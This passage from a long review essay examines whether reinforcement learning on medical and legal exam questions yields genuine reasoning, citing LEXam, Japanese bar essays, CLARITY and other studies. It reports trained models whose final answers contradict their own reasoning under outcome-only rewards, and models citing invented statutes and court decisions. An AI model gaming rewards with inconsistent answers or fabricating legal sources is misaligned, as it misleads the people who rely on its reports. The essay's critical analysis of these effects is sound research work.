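| Dates | 1.7 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Diagnosis | 8.3 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Risk | 7.9 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Severity | 8.8 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Dosage conversion | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
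| All | 9.7 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

RLVR greatly improved performance on physical measures but did not improve it on dosage conversion. One dosage question asks how much intravenous prednisolone is equivalent to a given dose of oral cortisone, which few general texts explain. Before RLVR, the model found a correct answer within twelve tries (pass@12) for only 3.4% of the dosage questions used in training. Across the seven question types, pass@12 before training predicted most of the variation in how much RLVR improved performance (R² = 0.91).

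Lin, Wu and Sun conclude that RLVR helps a model use knowledge it already has but can't add knowledge it lacks. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model learns nothing from a question when all twelve of its answers are wrong. Even a model that could learn an entirely new way to reason would first need to get one answer right by chance, so the correlation should appear whether or not RLVR can teach new reasoning.

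The comparison of familiar and unfamiliar formulas is more informative. Some of the test's laboratory, risk and severity questions need formulas or concepts absent from training. The model trained with both methods made large gains on questions with familiar formulas, often matching OpenAI's o3-mini. It did much worse on the unfamiliar ones, especially for risk and severity, where o3-mini kept a clear lead. If training taught any general skill at medical calculation, it did not make up for the missing formulas.

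Even so, when the model fails on an unfamiliar formula, the comparison doesn't show whether it didn't know the formula or knew it but failed to find the right values in the notes. An answer also counts only if it matches the key exactly, so some of the 31 points that RLVR added overall may come from learning how to write the result.

### Facts in the written reasoning

Another approach is to check the reasoning itself. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) used GPT-4o to split models' answers into steps and compare the facts in each step with medical textbooks. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps in Qwen2.5-7B from 49.7% to 60.2%. The training rewarded only the final answer, which a separate model checked, so it supplied no textbook facts. The paper concludes that the model learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false claims. In its example of a patient who loses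 their hearing after chemotherapy, the model trained only by imitation attributes the hearing loss to carboplatin and misdescribes how that drug works, while the version with added reinforcement learning correctly chooses cisplatin.

This is consistent with better access to stored knowledge, but also with sharpening that affects intermediate facts as well as final answers. In the paper's results for reinforcement learning after imitation, however, exam accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, while the share of correct steps rose only from 63.4% to 64.2%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, accuracy rose by 7 points while the share of correct steps fell by almost 5 points. Something other than more accurate intermediate facts must have produced most of these accuracy gains.

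The paper's second measure, information gain, is supposed to capture the quality of reasoning. After each step, the untrained model estimates how likely the correct answer is, expressed as perplexity, which is lower when the answer is more likely. Information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step. But when the falls are added together, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(PPL_{i-1} - PPL_i) = \frac{PPL_0 - PPL_t}{t}$$

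The intermediate values cancel, so the score depends only on the first value, the last value and the number of steps *t*. A model that reaches the same certainty in twice as many steps gets half the score, however good its steps are. The reported 38.9% fall in information gain after imitation may therefore largely reflect longer answers. The small rise after reinforcement learning, from 0.39 to 0.42, could come from slightly shorter answers.

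### Why greater reliability may still be a real gain

The sharpening account arguably undervalues what training achieves. A patient gets one answer, and nobody at the bedside can tell which of a model's sixteen answers is right, so a model that finds the diagnosis on nine of ten tries is far more useful than one that finds it on three.

Reliability also compounds over the steps of an argument. Suppose a diagnosis takes five steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all five on 3% of tries, and succeeds at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) on 40% of such questions. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model succeeds on 59% of single tries and pass@16 rises to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already perform every step. Sharpening individual steps can therefore produce complete chains of reasoning that the base model seldom managed,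 which for practical purposes is an ability to reason.

Some measurements support this view. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a study outside medicine, applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hadn't finished pretraining, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that imitation had already supplied the solutions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them. Many medical models are trained by imitation first, but *Med-RLVR* skipped that stage and still reports that reasoning emerged.

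On medical knowledge questions, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored the same as untrained Llama given a step-by-step prompt (56.9%). On reasoning questions, it scored 4.1 points higher. We would expect this pattern if the training taught new reasoning. But HuatuoGPT-o1 was also trained to imitate solutions written by GPT-4o, and the training runs that isolate reinforcement learning on exam questions don't show the same pattern.

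Reinforcement learning on exam questions seems mostly to make a model's answers more readable and more consistent, using knowledge the model already had. There is only weak evidence that it teaches a new, general way of reasoning, partly because few of these tests could have detected one.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

Pass@k would be much more informative on free-response questions, where blind guesses rarely succeed. Researchers would need to measure it before and after training, with a prompt that makes the base model's answers readable. They would also need a very accurate judge, because errors accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, a model that always answers a question wrong still has a 28% chance of passing within 16 tries.

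A better test of reasoning would use rules that no model can have memorised. Researchers could invent a clinical risk score, define it fully in the prompt, and compare how well a model applies it to a patient's notes before and after exam training. A marking program that is lenient about format could remove most of format's effect on the results. If the trained model still did better, it would have improved at finding the relevant facts and applying a rule to them, which is much of what a doctor does with a new guideline.

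## Bar and judicial exam scores against the quality of written legal answers

Many bar exams test the same law with both multiple-choice questions and written answers, so researchers can compare one model's results on both. In Japan, the multiple-choice part tests legal knowledge and reasoning, while the essays test analysis, organisation and argument (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025, *JBE-QA*). Nearly all the available results come from finished models, so they show how well a multiple-choice score predicts written work but don't measure transfer.

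### What a written answer adds

An essay question could use the same facts about the farmer who sold a field by oral agreement, but it would end with "Discuss the neighbor's rights" instead of four answer options.

| Step | With options | In an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the issue | Option A mentions that land contracts must be in writing | The writer must notice that nobody signed anything |
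| Choosing the rule | Options C and D state two versions of the exception | The writer must recall the exception and cite authority for it |
| Applying it to the facts | Choosing C is enough | The writer must explain why the fence and the barn matter more than the money |
| Arguing both sides | Not required | The writer must deal with the farmer's best reply, for example that a tenant might also build a fence |

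The first step in a written answer, working out what the question asks, is the easiest to get wrong without noticing. In *LEXAM* (2025), Fan, Ni and colleagues asked models whether Switzerland's statute on private international law applied when determining validity. The models instead named the law that governs the validity of the arbitration agreement, which is related but doesn't answer the question. Multiple-choice options would have shown them what the examiner wanted.

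Examiners also mark essays in more detail than multiple-choice answers, which are either right or wrong. The Thai Bar Council's grading rules have eight tiers, each with a range of marks. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), language models acting as graders had to choose a tier, name the decisive sections of the Civil and Commercial Code, and explain their choice. An essay that reaches the right result without citing the decisive section can lose marks.

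### GPT-4 and the American bar exam

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became known for passing a simulated American bar exam, the Uniform Bar Examination. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, the American exam had three parts: multiple-choice questions, essays, and practical tasks such as drafting a memo or a letter to a client. The original reports described strong results on both the essays and the multiple-choice questions. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later questioned how well the model had done compared with human examinees.

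An overall pass is a poor guide to written work because good multiple-choice results can make up for weak essays. Brazil's exam has a separate written stage, which requires argument, statutory interpretation and the formal conventions of Brazilian practice. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, models did much worse at this stage.

### Zurich law exams in two formats

Fan and colleagues built LEXam from 340 exams held in 116 courses at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. It covers Swiss, European and international law in German and English, with 4,696 multiple-choice questions and 2,841 open questions. Law professors wrote the model answers to the open questions, which average about 250 words.

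Fan and colleagues made most of the multiple-choice questions by splitting the exams' 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions into single statements and regrouping them. Each new question lists two to five statements, and each option names one combination of them as correct.

Twelve models have scores both on the written questions and on multiple-choice questions with sixteen options, where random guessing would get 6.25%:

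| Model | Sixteen options (%) | Written answers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 41.15 | 56.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.95 | 60.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.25 | 40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.67 | 51.74 |
| GPT-5-nano | 28.89 | 27.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.07 | 41.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.67 | 32.12 |
| Phi-4 | 21.40 | 38.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.88 | 41.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.35 | 10.00 |
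| Apertus-70B | 11.67 | 34.70 |
| Apertus-8B | 7.49 | 22.44 |

The rankings by exam score and by written answer quality are similar but far from identical, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). GPT-5-nano drops from fifth place on the exams to tenth on written answers, while Gemma 3 12B rises from ninth to fourth.

GPT-5-nano's drop may have more to do with empty or cut-off answers than with law. Its written scores vary much more from question to question than those of Gemma 2 9B, which has almost the same average (standard errors of 0.63 and 0.37). This could happen if many of its answers scored close to zero. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro has a similar spread and scored 12 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If empty or cut-off answers are the cause, these scores have the same problem as the medical scores that counted unreadable answers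 as wrong.

Gemma's rise is harder to dismiss, because it also does badly on questions with only four options, getting 29.9% right when guessing would average 25%. Phi-4 gets 40.7% of those questions right but scores slightly lower than Gemma on written answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that Gemma benefits from its multilingual training, and about 83% of the open test questions are in German, compared with 63% of the multiple-choice ones.

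The two sets also differ in subject. Swiss law accounts for 91.5% of the multiple-choice questions but only 62.8% of the open ones, while private law makes up 11.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 43.5% of the open ones. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the different questions. Public law was one of the models' better areas on open questions and their worst on multiple-choice questions, probably more because of the questions than because of the subject.

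The average scores don't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that models particularly struggle with open questions. GPT-5 leads both rankings in which it appears, with 70.2 out of 100 on written answers and 62.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions, and the two scales aren't comparable anyway. Written scores tended to fall as the professors' reference answers got longer, probably because those questions have more issues to find and more steps to explain. This is a better sign of difficulty than the averages.

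### What happens with more options

Fan and colleagues also took 385 questions with five statements each and changed only the number of options. These are the accuracies in percent for four of the seven models they tested:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
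| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

They see the decline as a warning that models rely on guessing and on misleading cues, but most of it can be explained more simply by the need to judge all five statements correctly. Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so a list of 32 options contains every possible combination. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time would be expected to score about 35% (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35), close to Gemini's 35.6%.

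Suppose the imaginary model had only four options, three of them random wrong combinations, and picked whichever was closest to its own judgements. It could often misjudge one of the statements and still choose correctly, because its exact combination of judgements usually wouldn't be on the list. With the same knowledge of law, it would score about 71%, close to Gemini's actual 68.6%.

A model that is right about four points of law out of five can often get full credit on a four-option question, where the answer choices can help it correct its mistake. In an essay, the fifth point stays wrong, and the rest of the argument may depend on it.

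### How LEXam grades written answers

Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, each score an answer by comparing it with the professor's, and the lowest score counts. Two of the researchers, who have doctoral-level legal training, wrote and adjusted the models' instructions, which include a penalty for invented citations.

Taking the lowest of the judges' scores counteracts two biases. GPT-4o alone scored answers an average of 1.19 points out of 10 higher than the human experts did, and the judges gave somewhat higher scores to models from their own families. The rule also changes the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 82.2 to 78.1 with GPT-4o as the only judge but trailed it by 67.4 to 70.2 under the lowest-score rule.

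Three Swiss legal experts independently scored the same 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10 to validate the judges. The experts' scores correlated at 0.70 and differed by about two points on average. Fan and colleagues then left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert's score or the combined judge's was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The judge's score was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, so it passed the test against all three experts.

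The combined judge's 71.3% is a good result, but less impressive than it sounds. On the same test, a program that gives every answer 3 out of 10 did as well as an expert 50.7% of the time, so one expert's score is evidently a noisy standard. The combined judge is still well above this baseline, whereas Qwen3-32B alone reached only 52.7% and DeepSeek-V3 57.3%.

The experts and the judge also had the fairly narrow task of measuring how much of the professor's answer the model had reproduced and subtracting points for mistakes. Sound extra material didn't affect the score. The test therefore supports using the judge to compare an answer with a reference solution, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a client could rely on the answer.

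### Why there is no human score for the open questions

Fan and colleagues had people answer some of the open questions but decided against comparing them with models. Students write short answers because their time is limited, and models have no such limit. The experts found that the judges agreed with them less on answers written by people, because the judges' instructions had been designed for models' answers. New instructions for human answers would have held people and models to different standards. Also, no student takes courses in every area that LEXam covers.

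The objection is reasonable, but if the judges mark concise human answers less accurately, the scores they give models may partly reflect length or a familiar style. Without a human score, we also can't tell whether GPT-5's 70.2 would be a good result for a law student.

In a small human comparison for multiple choice, two people answered 30 four-option questions about Swiss law. A bachelor's student got 60% right and a jurist with doctoral-level training got 80%. Fan and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that people with advanced legal training still outperformed the models they tested. One person's score on 30 questions is very weak evidence, since the jurist got 24 right but could easily have got 20 or 27 on another set.

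### Japanese bar essays marked by experts

Legal experts marked the answers in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026). A typical question concerns a trader who agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen. The examinee reads a long account of what happened and must then decide, with reasons, whether the seller can legally claim the price.

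The team used 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, three in each compulsory subject. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answered them under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample questions and answers from earlier exams, and with those samples plus the text of the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty each marked one subject. These are the average scores out of 100:

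| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

The 189 answers scored 25.6 on average, just above the real exam's minimum of 25, below which a candidate fails immediately. The experts rated 162 answers poor, 17 (9.0%) adequate (roughly 42 to 57 points), 10 (5.3%) good, and none excellent.

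Claude scored much higher with sample answers, mostly in constitutional law, where its average rose from 20.7 to 50.7. Some of this gain probably came from better presentation. When models saw only the question, the experts complained about unsuitable formats, such as fragments in bullet points, in 10 of the 36 answers they commented on. When models also saw sample answers, they did so in 2 of 32. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts hardly changed, from 13 of 36 to 10 of 32.

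### What supplying the statutes changed

Adding the statutes raised Claude's average by another 6.7 points, o3's by 1.1 and GPT-4o's by 0.8. Comments about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36, but weak application of the law to the facts remained about as common as before, in 10 of 36 answers.

Even this may overstate the value of looking up the law, because one of the researchers had selected the relevant articles with the help of published answers. A lawyer would have to find them in a complete set of statutes. The selection also reveals which issues the examiner has in mind, much as the options do in a multiple-choice question.

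A law graduate then checked every statute and court decision the models had cited, and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to statutes and 66.9% of the 441 references to court decisions were false. Supplying the statutes lowered Claude's overall share of false references from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%. GPT-4o's share barely changed, from 11.5% to 10.2%.

These percentages don't show how differently the models cite sources. Given only the question, o3 cited about 32 sources per answer, of which 11 were false, while GPT-4o cited about five, of which fewer than one was false on average. The experts still gave o3 nearly twice GPT-4o's score, perhaps because its answers contained about 21 accurate references each, compared with four in GPT-4o's. They may also have missed many of the false ones. The graduate found 539 false references in o3's 63 answers, but only seven of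 the experts' optional comments on o3 mention invented sources.

The low scores also need caution, because the experts marked no answers by human examinees. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing their results with real exam statistics. If these markers were stricter than the official ones, 25.6 is too low. Only one expert marked each subject, so it is impossible to tell whether o3 really did much worse on the Civil Code (10.7 with the question alone) than on the constitution (51.3), or whether the civil law expert was harsher. The comparisons between models are safer, because the same expert marked all three models' answers to each question.

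### The same models on Japanese multiple choice

Cao and colleagues tested the same versions of these three models on material from the multiple-choice part. They split questions from the 2015 to 2024 exams into 3,464 statements and had the models label each one true or false. They scored the labels with F1, as Berger and colleagues did in their chest X-ray study, but calculated it for true statements instead of findings.

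| Model | Statements, no examples | Statements, four examples | Essays, question alone | Essays, sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.708 | 0.731 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.686 | 0.708 | 22.3 | 30.4 |

GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Claude on the true/false statements but much lower on the essays, so a choice between them based on the true/false results would have favored the wrong model for written work. With sample answers, Claude's essay score is nearly double GPT-4o's.

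The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look. Since 47.6% of the statements are true, a program that always answered "true" would score 0.645. Claude's 0.686 is not much higher, although we can't work out from F1 alone how many statements it got right. So the models may have written poor essays because they didn't know Japanese law very well, rather than because they couldn't write about law they knew.

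*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) kept the exam's original questions, in which examinees judge several statements together. GPT-4.1 answered 40% of the questions on the 2024 paper correctly and scored 67 of 175 points, below the pass mark of 93. On Cao and colleagues' single statements, its F1 was 0.724. If its mistakes were evenly balanced between true and false statements, it judged about 74% of the statements correctly and would get three in a row right 40% of the time. Not every question has three statements, and Shin used only one year's exam, but errors on single statements may be enough to explain the low score on whole questions.

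Shin then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by supervised training on past questions. Training on 2,770 separate statements left the score at 64.0. Training on only 460 complete questions raised it to 92.3, and having the model check its own answer in a second pass raised it to 94.7. Shin concludes that training must keep the exam's format. The results fit that conclusion, but part of the gain could come from learning to produce the required strings of digits. Shin argues only that memorising answer patterns could not explain it. With the same self-check, the model trained on statements reached 80.7, compared with 76.3 for the model without fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned something useful.

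The pass in Shin's title refers only to the multiple-choice part of the exam. A model could pass by that measure while writing essays like the ones Choi and colleagues collected.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus date from between February 2024 and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, but most of the recent legal exam results are for multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues' latest results include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both answer about 52% of the sixteen-option questions correctly, but neither is among the models tested on written answers.

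The Korean legal technology company Law&Company claims that its SuperLawyer service answered every multiple-choice question on Korea's latest bar exam correctly. That gave it 375 points, 15 more than the person who came first in the exam, according to a Chosun Online news report (Ku, 2026). On the previous year's exam, it had at first answered 111 of 150 questions correctly. The service draws on 5.3 million precedents as well as statutes, so the score reflects a search system and a model together. Ku reports no result for written answers.

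The best evidence that newer models write good legal answers is GPT-5's score of 70.2 on LEXam. GPT-4o scored 56.9 there but only 16 to 18 on the Japanese essays, so the gap between exam knowledge and written work evidently depends on the written test used. LEXam's open questions average 174 words, while a single part of a Japanese question can run to 700 or 800 words in translation. The graders also differed, and GPT-4o may simply know less Japanese law than Swiss and international law.

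GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o in Zurich, so current models would probably also do better on the Japanese essays, though we can't predict by how much. The simplest way to find out would be for the same seven experts to mark a current model's essays mixed with real examinees' essays, without knowing which were which. This would also show how much of the low average came from strict marking.

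## What reinforcement learning on legal exam questions changes

The Swiss and Japanese results are for finished models, but measuring the effect of exam training requires comparing a trained model with its base. Two Chinese teams did this in 2025 using JEC-QA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from China's judicial exam. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model several of the medical teams also used.

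### More right answers and more contradictions

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the model on about 8,400 JEC-QA questions and tested it on another 2,100. In one JEC-QA question, two companies have agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, but one of them sues. The other goes to trial without objecting and produces the agreement only when it is about to lose. The court finds the agreement invalid, and the examinee has to say what happens next. The correct answer is that the trial continues. Some questions have several right options, and the model gets credit only if it chooses all of them and no others.

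The reward paid for the right options and the right format. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether the options that the reasoning endorsed were the ones in the final answer. These are the results in percent, with the last row calculated from the others:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 29.3 | 58.5 | +29.2 |
| Reasoning matches the answer | 92.3 | 69.3 | −23.0 |
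| Right answer, matching reasoning | 28.5 | 45.0 | +16.5 |
| Right answer, contradictory reasoning | 0.8 | 13.5 | +12.7 |

Accuracy doubled, but more than 40% of the gain came from responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer. Unreadable answers, which inflated some of the medical gains, can't explain much of this gain, because DeepSeek-V3 could match the base model's reasoning to its answer 92% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts correlated at only 0.61 with a human annotator's, but the rise in contradictions from 8% to 31% is probably too large to come from checking errors alone.

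The same training on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, had a much milder effect. Right answers rose from 49.4% to 63.6%, while the share of responses whose reasoning matched their answer fell from 88.7% to 81.3%. Right answers with contradictory reasoning fell slightly, from 6.9% to 5.8%, so they did not contribute to the gain. The effect may have been milder because each MedQA question has only one right option. On the legal exam, where the number of right options varies, much of the increase in contradictions came from responses that accepted several options in their reasoning and then left some of them out of the answer.

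### How the reward allows contradictions

As with the medical exam items, the reward for correctness depends only on the final answer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues sampled six responses per question. Suppose all six responses to the arbitration question wrongly argue that the court should dismiss the case, but only five choose dismissal and the sixth chooses to continue the trial. The formula for group-relative advantages gives the sixth response +2.24 and the others −0.45 each. The update therefore reinforces the sixth response, even though its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning.

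The trained model's answers contradicted its reasoning in 42% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. The explanation above, on its own, would predict more contradictions among right answers. Training seems to have made the model's answers less consistent with its reasoning in general, especially on hard questions.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues also turned each option into a separate statement and regrouped the statements into new questions. The legal content stayed the same, but the model could no longer use relations between the original options, such as two that can't both be true. The model gave a right answer with matching reasoning on 14.5% of the regrouped questions before training and 14.6% after. By the same measure, the trained model scored higher than GPT-4o on the original questions (45.0% to 39.5%) but lower on the regrouped ones (14.6% to 20.3%).

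This suggests that much of the exam gain depended on the original sets of options. The evidence would be stronger if plain accuracy were also reported. The trained model's reasoning matched its answer in only 55.4% of its responses to the regrouped questions, so it may have chosen more right answers than before while contradicting itself more often.

### A penalty for contradictions

To fix the problem, Lin, Jiang and colleagues had a small general model read the reasoning and list the options it endorsed. If the list differed from the final answer, or if the reasoning made no clear judgement, the response lost a point. Leaving out the small format penalty, the rewards are:

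| Response | Ordinary reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, matching reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, contradictory reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, matching reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, contradictory reasoning | 0 | −1 |

With the penalty, all six responses to the arbitration question score 0, and the update no longer favours the contradictory one. The checker only has to recognise that "option C is correct" endorses C, which takes no legal knowledge. But it must be able to follow the reasoning, so training began with a short stage that rewarded the model for discussing the options one at a time. Without this stage, the model learned to write short, superficial arguments.

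The full method, which also trained on regrouped questions, raised the share of legal responses with matching reasoning to 94.1%. Right answers with matching reasoning rose to 54.4%, compared with 45.0% after ordinary training, but accuracy regardless of reasoning was 2.1 points lower, at 56.4%. The 7.5% accuracy gain in the paper's abstract refers to right answers with matching reasoning, averaged over law and medicine. Even without regrouped questions in training, the penalty raised the score on the regrouped test from 14.6% to 23.7%.

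A consistent argument can still rest on the wrong rule. People who had passed the judicial exam rated 50 legal responses on a five-point scale. The full method scored 3.1 for correctness, compared with 3.0 for ordinary training, and 2.8 for professionalism, which covers the accuracy of the law cited, compared with 2.6. Both scored 2.9 for readability. With so few responses, these differences could easily be due to chance. The raters didn't score the base model in this comparison, so the results don't show whether they would have judged the arguments better or worse after ordinary exam training.

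The study also directly tests transfer to open-ended legal tasks, using legal questions and summaries from the LexEval collection. It scores answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the sequence of words in an answer with a reference text. Ordinary exam training raised the score from 24.9 to 26.6, and the full method raised it to 27.2. Training with the consistency penalty but without regrouped questions lowered it to 23.6. The changes are small, and ROUGE-L is a poor test of legal advice because it would score "the court must continue the trial" and "the court must not continue the trial" as nearly identical.

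### A reward for legal validity

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, tried to reward the legal argument itself. Their reward gives 0.9 for the right answer, 0.1 for the right format and up to 0.2 for legal validity. A model judges validity by whether the reasoning agrees with the answer key, follows the form of a legal syllogism (a rule, the facts and a conclusion) and cites the law properly.

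A right answer after worthless reasoning is still rewarded far more than a wrong answer after good reasoning. If the reasoning in all six arbitration responses scores 0 for validity, the contradictory one gets the same +2.24 as before. The validity score matters most when every response in a group has the right answer, because it then determines which ones the update makes more likely.

The team first trained the model to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and then used reinforcement learning. They also report each stage separately. (The label "RL" in their results appears to mean reinforcement learning without imitation first.) Scores are in percent:

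| Training | Judicial exam questions | LawBench | LexEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Imitation alone | 33.3 | 52.2 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 35.6 | 54.2 | 60.6 |
| Both | 39.5 | 56.6 | 63.5 |

The smaller gains on LawBench and LexEval may not be transfer. Both are broader collections that include written tasks, but each score averages 20 or more tasks, some of them multiple choice, and the paper doesn't break the averages down. The gains could come entirely from tasks that resemble the training questions. Cai, Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the model's step-by-step reasoning. They report that the validity reward made exam accuracy rise faster and further, but not whether it made the arguments more valid.

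The finished model answered 53.8% of single-answer questions correctly but only 23.2% of those with several right answers. A model that judged each of four options correctly 69% of the time would get all four right on about 23% of questions. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on the multiple-answer questions to 33.1% without further training, so the model could often produce the right answer but did not do so consistently.

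### Rewarding the outcome of a written analysis

Two other teams trained models to write case analyses, using court judgments as the right answers. An outcome reward based on a judgment works like one based on an exam question.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese tort cases, first by imitation and then with one of two rewards. One checked the outcome, and the other came from a model trained to prefer complete, correct and well-ordered reasoning. A judge model scored different parts of the analysis out of 100:

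| Part of the analysis | Untrained | After imitation | Then outcome reward | Then reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in dispute | 34.2 | 39.0 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| Statute | 42.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| Liability | 34.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Damages | 28.5 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Judgment | 26.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Overall | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

The outcome reward slightly improved the final judgment, but the scores for the dispute and the statute fell. This is what we would expect from a reward that does not score the argument, though the changes are small enough that another training run might not repeat them. Imitation lowered the statute score more than the outcome reward did, and the score for identifying the dispute fell even under the reward for reasoning.

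*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses Korean judgments to score models' legal reasoning out of ten. A response earns 5 points for predicting the court's order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for deciding them correctly. Gemma 3 4B scored 4.02 before training, 4.31 after training on the final order alone, and 4.77 after training on the whole score. Some or all of the 0.29-point gain from training on the order alone may come from predicting the order better, rather than from better analysis of the issues.

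Training on the whole score made the model's conclusions more accurate but led it to mention fewer issues, even though mentioning an issue earns points. Lee, On and colleagues suggest that a mistake on a minor issue can lead the model to the wrong conclusion. In a case with four issues, for example, raising one earns half a point. The model scores higher by leaving that issue out if it would decide it wrongly and raising it would lower the chance of predicting the order by more than 10 percentage points. A lawyer can't safely leave the issue out, because the other side may raise it anyway. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and cases raised its score by about 0.4 points and also led it to mention more issues.

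### Thomson on short tests and legal tasks

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal databases. The researchers adapted two general Qwen models through further pretraining, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. They also report scores for the Snowdon models, which are the same Qwen models retrained to follow a different set of values.

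| Test | Large: Qwen | Large: Snowdon | Large: Thomson | Small: Qwen | Small: Snowdon | Small: Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| Legal summaries | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 73.4 |

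The evaluation includes 608 bar exam questions, but the headline results don't include a separate score for them. The closest category is legal reasoning, where the large model gained 6.7 points. It gained 15.1 points on the Harvey benchmark, a set of legal tasks for AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps, often with tools). The small model gained about the same on both, 3.5 and 3.9 points, so only the large model improved much more on the practical tasks.

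Snowdon already had 4.3 points of the large model's 6.7-point gain on legal reasoning, although its retraining was about values. On the Harvey benchmark, it scored 14 points below the original Qwen model. If Thomson started from Snowdon, as the order of the training steps suggests, the later stages added 29 points on the Harvey benchmark and only 2.4 on legal reasoning. These scores don't separate the effects of the individual later stages. The gains on practical tasks are weak evidence that exam skill transfers, because the reinforcement learning included research reports and rewards for accurate citations, so the gains could come from practising similar tasks.

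Scores on bar questions could also be a misleading measure of legal ability, because models may have seen the questions in training. According to *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), the publicly released questions from past exams are in a widely available training set. Such exposure affects absolute scores more than before-and-after comparisons, as long as the later training doesn't include the same questions.

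Legal experts also compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, without knowing which was which, in a study of more than 3,000 rated conversations. They clearly preferred Thomson on legal questions, but the study compared complete systems and didn't isolate the model's contribution. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the others could search the web, and access to the databases may explain much of the preference.

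### What this implies for legal drafting

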